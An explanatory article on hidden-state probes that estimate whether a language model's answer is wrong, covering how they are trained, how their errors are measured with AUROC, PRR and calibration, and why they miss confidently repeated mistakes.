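# Probes that estimate whether a language model's answer can be trusted, and how far to trust the probe

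## What a reliability probe is and how its errors are counted

A reliability probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Wrong answers from these models read as fluently as right ones, so the probe uses numbers inside the model rather than the wording of the answer. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. When the score is high, the software around the model can withhold the answer, look the fact up or pass the question to a person.

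### From a prompt to a score

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers using those for earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

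A probe takes one of these hidden states, *h*, and computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The weights *w* are a list of numbers, one for each number in the hidden state *h*. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The result, *p*, is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. (Many papers fit the probe to right answers, in which case *p* is one minus the probe's score.) Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares the probe to a stethoscope. It measures the computation from outside, and the model itself may not use what the probe finds.

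The weights are learned from graded examples. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a typical probe for Qwen3-14B, an open model that generates a passage of reasoning before each answer. They asked the model 10,000 trivia questions. A larger model graded the answers as right or wrong, and the researchers checked 700 of the grades by hand. For each answer, they stored the hidden state at the last token before the answer began. Then, leaving the language model unchanged, they fitted *w* and *b* by logistic regression, a standard procedure that adjusts them to match the scores to the grades as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its examples. They repeated the fit at every layer and chose layer 24 of 40, which performed best on a separate set of questions.

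The test questions have to be new to the probe, and splitting the data at random doesn't guarantee this. Kirin traced inflated results in earlier work to a random split that put examples built from the same source item in both the training and test sets.

The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which an answer is flagged. For example, when one of the trivia questions asked which UK city became European City of Culture in 1990, Qwen3-14B answered York with a stated confidence of 85%. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was *p* = 0.335, so a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged the error, but a threshold of 0.5 would have missed it.

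### Early work and what followed

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a question alone whether they could answer it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They added a small extra output to the model to make the prediction, and retrained the whole model with it. In a model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the predictor separated the trivia questions the model could answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a story-completion test that it had not seen in training, the AUROC fell to 0.606.

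In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model. They used 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities and chemical elements, and trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of sentences correctly for one language model and 83% for another, where guessing would give about 50%.

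They also ran into the threshold problem. On sentences that a model had generated itself, the last-layer classifier was only 62% accurate with the default cutoff of 0.5. When they used 30% of those sentences to find a better cutoff, accuracy on the rest was 71%. In terms of *p*, the better cutoff was about 0.13.

Researchers then replaced the neural network with the linear formula above. *Truth is Universal* (2024) traces one weakness of the early classifiers to their training data, because a classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. On trivia answers from the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last generated token reached an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the token that carries the answer itself ("Hartford"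 in a sentence about Connecticut's capital) reached 0.85. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, applied the same formula to a 70-billion-parameter model, scoring every token of long answers to catch invented names, dates and citations.

Researchers have since applied probes to computer code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on the last token of the prompt predicts whether a program will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, before the model has generated a line. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that ordinary logistic regression matched or beat all twelve more elaborate designs they tested, with an average AUROC of 0.952. That figure comes from a controlled setting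 of paired factual and false examples, and a probe on a model's own free answers should not be expected to match it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. At some threshold the probe flags 150 answers.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 760 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

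The probe is meant to detect wrong answers, so a wrong answer is the "positive" case, as illness is in a medical test. The 90 wrong answers it doesn't flag are false negatives, or misses, and they give a miss rate of 45% of the errors. The probe also flags 40 of the 800 right answers, or 5%. Of the 850 unflagged answers, 10.6% are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. The probe therefore roughly halves the error rate among the answers people use, even though it misses nearly half of the errors, and a vendor would probably quote the first result and a critic the second.

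A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more right answers. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the questions the model gets wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the two rates stayed the same, the probe would flag 55 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so a flag would be correct 55% of the time, down from 73%.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the wrong answer has the higher score in 136,000 of them. AUROC makes probes easy to compare, but it doesn't show the miss rate. Even a probe that output only the flags in the table would have an AUROC of 0.75, with ties counting as half.

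AUROC usually pools the answers to all questions, so a probe can score well just by recognising the questions that a model tends to get wrong. Xi and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and found an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B.

The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, measures how much good it does to discard the answers with the highest scores. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, describe the calculation. Discard answers one at a time, highest score first, and plot the average quality of what remains. The area under that curve (AUC) enters the formula

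PRR = (AUC of the probe − AUC of random discarding) / (AUC of ideal discarding − AUC of random discarding)

In the example, random discarding leaves accuracy at 80% however many answers are discarded, so its area is 0.80. Ideal discarding removes all 200 wrong answers first and has an area of about 0.98. A probe with an area of 0.89 is halfway between them and has a PRR of 0.5. A negative PRR means that the probe's scores do worse than random discarding. PRR also works when answers are graded on a scale, as with summaries, whereas AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong.

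Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between a probe's scores and the actual error rates. Of the answers that a calibrated probe scores at 0.2, a fifth are wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, answers are sorted by score into bins, typically ten. The gap between the average score and the actual error rate is calculated for each bin, and the gaps are averaged, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. On trivia questions, Xi and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.015 for their probe and 0.178 for the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated in words. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that probes outperform stated confidence in all three domains it covers, though the gain in mathematics is modest.

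A probe can be well calibrated without being useful. If it gave every answer in the table a score of 0.2, it would be perfectly calibrated, since a fifth of the answers are wrong, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Halving every score of a well-calibrated probe would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score near 0.5 can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data. For example, "When does the shop close?" has no single right answer if the question does not name the shop. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or knowledge. A model trained mostly on English text will be uncertain in a language that was rare in its training data, and more text in that language would help.

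Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey, give the usual way to separate the two. Imagine many versions of a model, all consistent with the training data. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities spreads over the possible answers, and the total divides as follows:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each version's prediction + disagreement between versions

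The average entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. If every version gives two answers a 50% chance each, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the versions are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other, all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so a single *p* does not distinguish them. The division also applies to the probe itself, because a few thousand graded answers do not determine its weights exactly.

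### What probes compete with, and who can use them

The alternative to a probe that takes the least compute is output confidence, found by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes. If "Glas" gets 0.9 and "gow" then gets 0.8, the answer "Glasgow" has an output confidence of 0.72. Long sentences and rare words lower output confidence whether or not the answer is true. Azaria and Mitchell found that one model gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". Their classifier put the chance of falsehood at 0.97 for the first sentence and 0.38 for the second. On short answers, where length matters less, output confidence is competitive with probes. Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.57 for it on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.63 for a good probe tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

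Semantic entropy needs more computation because the model must answer the same question several times. It measures how much the meaning of those answers varies. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris") and computed the entropy over the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean Paris and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

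Studies using different tasks and probes disagree on whether a probe or semantic entropy is better at detecting errors. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final hidden state, over 30 combinations of task and model. Obeso and colleagues found that their probe did better on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy.

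A probe needs much less computation than repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), which trains probes to predict semantic entropy, puts the computation for repeated sampling at 5 to 10 times that for a single answer. A probe reads a hidden state that the model has already computed while answering, and adds one multiplication and a sum.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations (its internal numbers). In practice, the company that operates the model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a customer who receives only text does not. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, get around this by feeding the question and the finished answer to a second, open model and training the probe on that model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues instead used a probe to produce training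 data. They replaced the confidence figures in Qwen3-14B's sampled answers with the probe's scores and trained the base version of the model on the result. On unfamiliar question sets, the calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and the trained model needed no probe when answering.

However it is presented to the user, a single score leaves out three things. The first is how much the score would vary between probes. The York answer had a *p* of 0.335, but a probe trained on a different 10,000 questions might give about 0.3 or might give 0.6. The second is how easily a small change in wording would change the result. A slight rewording could have produced Glasgow, or York with a very different score. The third is how reliable the score is for that type of question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe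 that was well calibrated on new problems but still missed some types of failure more often than others. If Qwen3-14B gets most questions about cities of culture wrong, a score of 0.335 on one of them is less trustworthy than the same score on a question about capital cities.

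## What the probe reads and what it is trained to predict

The formula for *p* does not specify which hidden state to use. A model with 32 layers produces 1,600 hidden states while writing a 50-token answer, and a probe normally uses one of them or an average of a few. The probe's builder must also decide whether a weighted sum is flexible enough and what the probe should be trained to predict.

### Which layer

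Probes tend to work best on layers in the middle or later part of a model, though the exact choice makes only a modest difference. Lee and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was between the 12th and 14th of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset, and the 18th of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. On average, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918. Averaging the scores of probes at the five best layers gave 0.954, so the main benefit of averaging is not having to pick a single layer.

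Useful information can appear much earlier. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues report that probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4. In large models, however, the best layer can be close to the end. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) compared three sizes of the open model Qwen3. When the probe read after the answer, the best layer was typically the 19th of 28 in the smallest model, the 25th of 36 in the next and the 57th of 64 in the largest. The best layer's position varies less when counted from the end, since all three are 7 to 11 layers before the last.

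### Which tokens

A probe can read the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt or at a token in the answer. Reading it at the prompt allows a warning before the model writes anything. But because the model chooses tokens partly at random, the same hidden state can lead to the answer "York" on one run and "Glasgow" on the next. Both answers then get the same score, even if only one is correct.

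Studies disagree about which token in the answer a probe should read. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work much better on the token that carries the answer itself. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found no such advantage. Across three models and three question sets, the last token gave better results than the answer tokens in five cases, worse results in three and the same in one. They had told the models to answer as briefly as possible, so the last token was probably never far from the answer, which may explain why the two studies differ.

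A long answer needs more than one score, so Obeso and colleagues score every token and give each name, date or citation the highest score of any token inside it. An average would dilute the signal when only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". For the same reason, training starts by fitting the probe to every token and gradually shifts the emphasis to the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

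### Choosing tokens by their uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues average hidden states before the probe sees them, and use the model's uncertainty about each token to choose which ones to average. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Zhou and colleagues treat the *K* highest logits, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, as amounts of evidence and compute

epistemic uncertainty = *K* / [(*a*₁ + 1) + (*a*₂ + 1) + … + (*a*ₖ + 1)]

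If ten logits all equal 20, the result is 10/210, or about 0.05. If they all equal 5, it is 10/60, or about 0.17. This takes far less computation than comparing many versions of a model, but it makes the strong assumption that the absolute size of the logits is meaningful. Adding the same constant to every logit changes this measure, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The method ranks the answer's tokens by this number, selects some of them, averages their hidden states and fits a logistic regression to the average. The researchers tried several selections, including the most uncertain tokens, the least uncertain tokens and fixed positions such as the first and last, and reported the best. The models were Fanar-1-9B (built mainly for Arabic), Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives AUROC, and the bottom row is the unweighted average of the nine results.

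| Model and questions | Output confidence | Answer tokens | Last token | One token chosen by uncertainty | Average of several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.709 | 0.734 |
| Fanar, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| Fanar, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.827 | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
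| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.635 | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.733 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.818 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.683 | 0.773 | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.786 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.724 | 0.768 |

The averaged version beats output confidence in eight of the nine rows. Overall, it does no better than the last token alone, even though reporting the best of several selections gave it an advantage. It is also unclear whether uncertain tokens are the useful ones. The paper concludes that they are, but according to its chart labels, its strongest selection combines the last token with the five tokens of *lowest* uncertainty.

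A second experiment in the same paper shows how uncertainty can mislead. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions that come with a supporting passage and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to support a plausible wrong answer. Each model answered every question 15 times under each of three conditions: with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. The researchers then selected the questions that a model answered mostly correctly with no passage and mostly incorrectly with the false one. On these questions, epistemic uncertainty became more concentrated at low values in all three models, most sharply in Gemma, although a conflict between the passage and what the model had learned might be expected to raise it. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, showed little change.

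The prompt in these tests told the models to answer only from the supplied sources, so their confidence was partly about what the passage said. That makes the result less surprising, but the instruction comes from the documentation for a commercial search product, and a customer of such a product would still get a confident wrong answer. The AUROC figures in the table come from questions without added passages, so they don't show whether a probe would catch these errors.

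### Linear or nonlinear

Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions. The points for right answers form one cloud and the points for wrong answers form another. If the clouds have the same shape but different centres, they differ by a mean shift, which a weighted sum can detect. The clouds could also differ in other ways. For example, if one surrounded the other, a weighted sum would miss the difference but a neural network could detect it.

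Lee and colleagues argue that the hidden states for right and wrong answers differ overwhelmingly by a shift in their mean. They tested three models on three datasets, having each model read right and wrong answers written in advance. For each of the nine combinations, they subtracted the average hidden state for right answers from the average for wrong ones to get a single direction. Scoring each answer only by its position along that direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression using all the dimensions reached 0.928, or 0.952 with a strong penalty on large weights. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, AUROC fell to 0.499.

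That last number is less informative than it looks, because logistic regression cannot improve its fit by giving weight to any direction once two clouds have the same centre. It would fall to about chance even if the clouds still differed in other ways. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network was a better test, since the network could have used differences in shape. The network's AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations.

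The way the numbers in a hidden state vary together explains most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which all answers vary a lot. A classical method that allows for this shared variation, but still assumes that the clouds differ only in their centres, reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

Lee and colleagues built twelve more elaborate designs for comparison, including one that tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer and one that translates it into scores for vocabulary words. Eleven of them scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on the main test, and the twelfth only applies when moving a probe between datasets. Because the researchers built these designs themselves, they are a weaker comparison than published methods tuned by their inventors. One published method, CLAP, which learns how to combine information across layers, scored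 0.928. Lee and colleagues also ran linear probes on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.865 for the smallest to 0.979 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, though they analysed the shape of the clouds only in the original three models.

A trial on one model and one dataset also tested whether the direction affects what the model does. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states away from the "wrong" side raised its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, and pushing them towards that side lowered it. Pushing along ten random directions had no systematic effect.

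The main limit on the finding is that the answers were written in advance. In a small trial with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues applied the direction found from prewritten answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the mean-shift directions for the two kinds of answer were almost unrelated. The finding therefore describes how a model represents true and false text it is given, and the model may represent its own mistakes differently. Lee and colleagues cite Liang and Wang (2025), who found that neural-network probes outperformed linear ones on freely generated text.

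Mrykhin and Malykh improved on a plain linear probe for models' own answers while keeping the classifier linear. They insert a few vectors, often about five, into the model's input as if they were extra words, and train them together with the probe's weights. The model's weights stay fixed, but the extra input changes its hidden states. AUROC clearly improved in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.11. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, it rose from 0.762 to 0.856. Training took about 85 minutes on a high-end processor in that case, and the model has to process the text again with the vectors in place.

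Some of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted their plain probe with the default penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues started from the same default and gained 0.022 just by making the penalty much stronger. Strengthening the penalty takes little effort and is worth trying before any new design.

### What the probe is trained to predict

Suppose a model answers the City of Culture question ten times, writing York seven times and Glasgow three times. There are three common ways to turn this into a training target:

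- Graded correctness gives each York answer a 1 and each Glasgow answer a 0.
- The share of wrong answers is 0.7, and all ten answers get that value.
- Semantic entropy is 0.61, again for all ten.

Only the first target distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The other two describe how the model handles the question as a whole, so they suit a probe that reads the prompt before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues sample 15 answers per question and use the share that are correct to sort questions into mostly right and mostly wrong, but they train their probes on graded answers.

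Computing semantic entropy requires no answer key, so any collection of questions can serve as training data for a probe that predicts it. To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues first have the model write its most likely answer and store a hidden state from that answer. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low, choosing the cutoff that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored hidden state. After training, the probe needs only one answer to each question.

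Kossen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for training probes to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model and on graders who make mistakes. In their tests, semantic entropy probes did better on new kinds of question than probes trained on correctness, but worse than sampling ten answers.

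Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If the model writes the wrong answer, York, all ten times, the graded correctness label and the share of wrong answers are both 1, but semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a question the model always gets right. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give that error the lowest possible score.

Later work has mostly used graded labels. Lee and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.921 for a semantic entropy probe and 0.957 for a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the semantic entropy probe used the last layer and the linear probe used the best layer. The study also used prewritten answers, which is far from the setting that semantic entropy probes were designed for.

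### Whether probes add anything to output confidence

A probe might perform well because it uses information that the output probabilities already contain. Comparing AUROCs does not show whether this is the case, because a probe can have a higher AUROC than output confidence while mostly duplicating it. A probe with a lower AUROC can still detect errors that output confidence misses.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested how much a probe's score overlaps with the model's confidence. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. On GPT-2 124M, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514.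 It fell to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top token, which roughly means comparing tokens on which the model was equally confident. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and for the overall size of the hidden state removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range from 44% to 76%.

Some signal remained under stricter controls. When Carmichael also controlled for how widely the model spread its probabilities over the vocabulary, the correlation for GPT-2 124M fell to 0.211. In a separate test, controlling for the output of a small neural network trained to predict loss from the last layer cut the correlation that remained after the basic control by about half, to 0.140.

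How much of the correlation remains after controls depends heavily on the model. With the basic controls, it was 0.263 for Qwen2.5-3B but 0.091 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is close to what an uninformative probe produces. The cleanest comparison is within Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens) all had correlations near 0.10, while six other designs had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the models with a low final correlation, the correlation was 0.314 early in training and fell to 0.106 by the end, while the model kept improving at predicting text.

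The paper's title attributes this to architecture, but its results suggest that training also matters. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden state size, but they scored 0.313 and 0.093 respectively.

The practical gain over output confidence was small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and had the probe and output confidence each flag 20% of tokens. On GPT-2 124M, the errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have given 13.0%. On three question-answering tests, the probe's figure was usually between 11% and 13%, but Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for these tests.

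These results may not apply directly to probes that predict wrong answers. We would expect a large overlap between loss and output confidence because loss is calculated from the output probabilities, whereas whether "Glasgow" is correct depends on facts outside the model. Few studies of answer correctness apply this control, so the equivalent of the 60% figure is unknown for them.

### Long answers and invented details

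Probes have their clearest advantage in long answers, where output confidence depends heavily on the wording. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to check the separate claims in a long answer. Carmichael describes the results as competitive, though the method needs only a single pass through the model.

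Obeso and colleagues got training labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation in an answer and mark it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Because some labels are wrong, even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes when scored against them.

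They compared the linear probe with three measures based on the model's output: the probability of the chosen tokens, the spread of probabilities at each token, and semantic entropy. They also tested a version of the probe that trains small adjustments to the language model's weights. The table gives AUROC, and each row includes only the best of the three output measures.

| Test | Model | Best output measure | Linear probe | Probe with adjusted model |
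|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long factual answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Long medical answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Short trivia answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
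| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe leads by 0.09 to 0.23 on long answers, but the spread of the output probabilities does better on short trivia answers from the smaller model, and semantic entropy does slightly better on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which Carmichael found almost no signal beyond output confidence. A probe can evidently help spot invented details even in a model where it adds little to predicting token loss.

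Adjusting the model's weights improves detection in every row but can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising any change in the output probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter model then behaved almost exactly as before, and the AUROC on long factual answers was still 0.890.

The linear probe still misses many invented details. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine details in long factual answers, it catches 59% of the invented ones in the smaller model and 65% in the larger. With adjusted models, it catches 68% and 72%. Because the probe is designed to look for invented names, it may also miss the error in an answer that credits a real book to the wrong real author.

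## Why a single score misses wrong answers

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes that missed more than a third of the invented details in long answers. Such misses have at least four causes, and each needs a different fix.

### Four causes of a miss

The York answer, with its score of 0.335, could have slipped through for any of them.

The hidden state may not distinguish the error from a right answer. If the model produces "York" in the same way that it produces correct answers about other cities, the hidden states will lie in the same part of the space, and no set of probe weights can separate the wrong answer from the correct ones.

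The probe may also have had too little relevant data to determine its weights. Perhaps only a handful of the 10,000 training questions concern cultural awards, and many sets of weights would fit those few about equally well. A measure of second-order uncertainty (uncertainty about the score itself) could show that the 0.335 was partly luck.

Sometimes a score misses a wrong answer because of the prompt's wording, and a small rephrasing would have changed the answer or the score. Measuring prompt sensitivity means rephrasing the prompt on purpose to see how much the answer or the score changes.

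Finally, the question may be of a type too rare to have much effect on the probe's training. The probe uses one set of weights for every question. If only 20 of the 10,000 training questions are about cities of culture, getting those 20 right hardly improves the overall fit. A record of failure regions, the groups of similar questions that the model gets wrong unusually often, could be used to flag such questions.

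None of these three signals fixes the first cause. If the hidden state for York looks like that of a right answer, probes trained on different samples will tend to agree on a low score, and the model may keep answering York even if the question is reworded. Knowing that the question lies in a failure region would cast doubt on every answer there, but wouldn't distinguish York from the correct ones. The missing information must come from outside the model, for example from a search, a person or a second model.

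### Errors that look right from the inside

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation for the first cause. It distinguishes factual errors where the model has no strong association between its answer and the subject of the question from those where the association is strong but false. The model recalls a strong false association much as it would recall a fact, and the hidden states for these errors overlap with those for correct answers. York would be an error of the second kind if the training text had linked it strongly with British culture.

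Earlier work suggested that probes seldom correct a model's confident mistakes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the outputs of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers each. The probes were right more often. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%. This advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers. On two of the three question sets, the probe rarely assigned high probability to the right answer when the model was confident in the wrong one. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's own beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the output contained some information that the probe missed.

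### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident mistakes by looking for the ones a model repeats. They started with the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness but favours likely tokens more than usual. Two answers counted as equivalent if a separate language model judged that each implied the other. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples were equivalent to it and to one another, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

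The cutoff is strict, and chance affects how an error is classified. A model with a 5% chance of answering differently on each try would still give 15 matching samples 46% of the time.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. All nine models date from 2024, but if the trend continues, any method that relies on inconsistency will miss a growing share of errors.

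The researchers compared how hard the two types are to detect by building one dataset with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, matching the numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the "own verdict" row, the model reads its answer and judges whether it is true.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
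|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of about 0, lower than that of many right answers. The probe's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because the probe does not use the repeated samples. Across four models and two question sets, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors. These probes were trained specifically on self-consistent errors, so an ordinary probe trained on a mixture might do worse.

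Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states may not contain enough information to detect these errors. Later results are more encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained linear probes on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from companies' financial filings. Wang sampled eight extra answers to a question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. Confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. The next table gives AUROC. Its output measures are token probabilities and the model's own verdict.

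| Model | Best output measure, confident answers | Probe, confident answers | Probe, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.701 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.715 |

For two of the three models, the probe did better on confident answers than on the rest, which seems to contradict Tan and colleagues. The results may differ because the studies compared different sets of answers. Right answers tend to be consistent, so in Tan and colleagues' test a probe can spot an inconsistent error just by detecting that the model is uncertain. Wang compared confident errors only with confident right answers, and uncertain errors only with uncertain right answers, which removes most of that advantage. If this explanation is right, part of the 0.92 came from detecting uncertainty, and a probe without that signal reaches between 0.70 and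 0.80.

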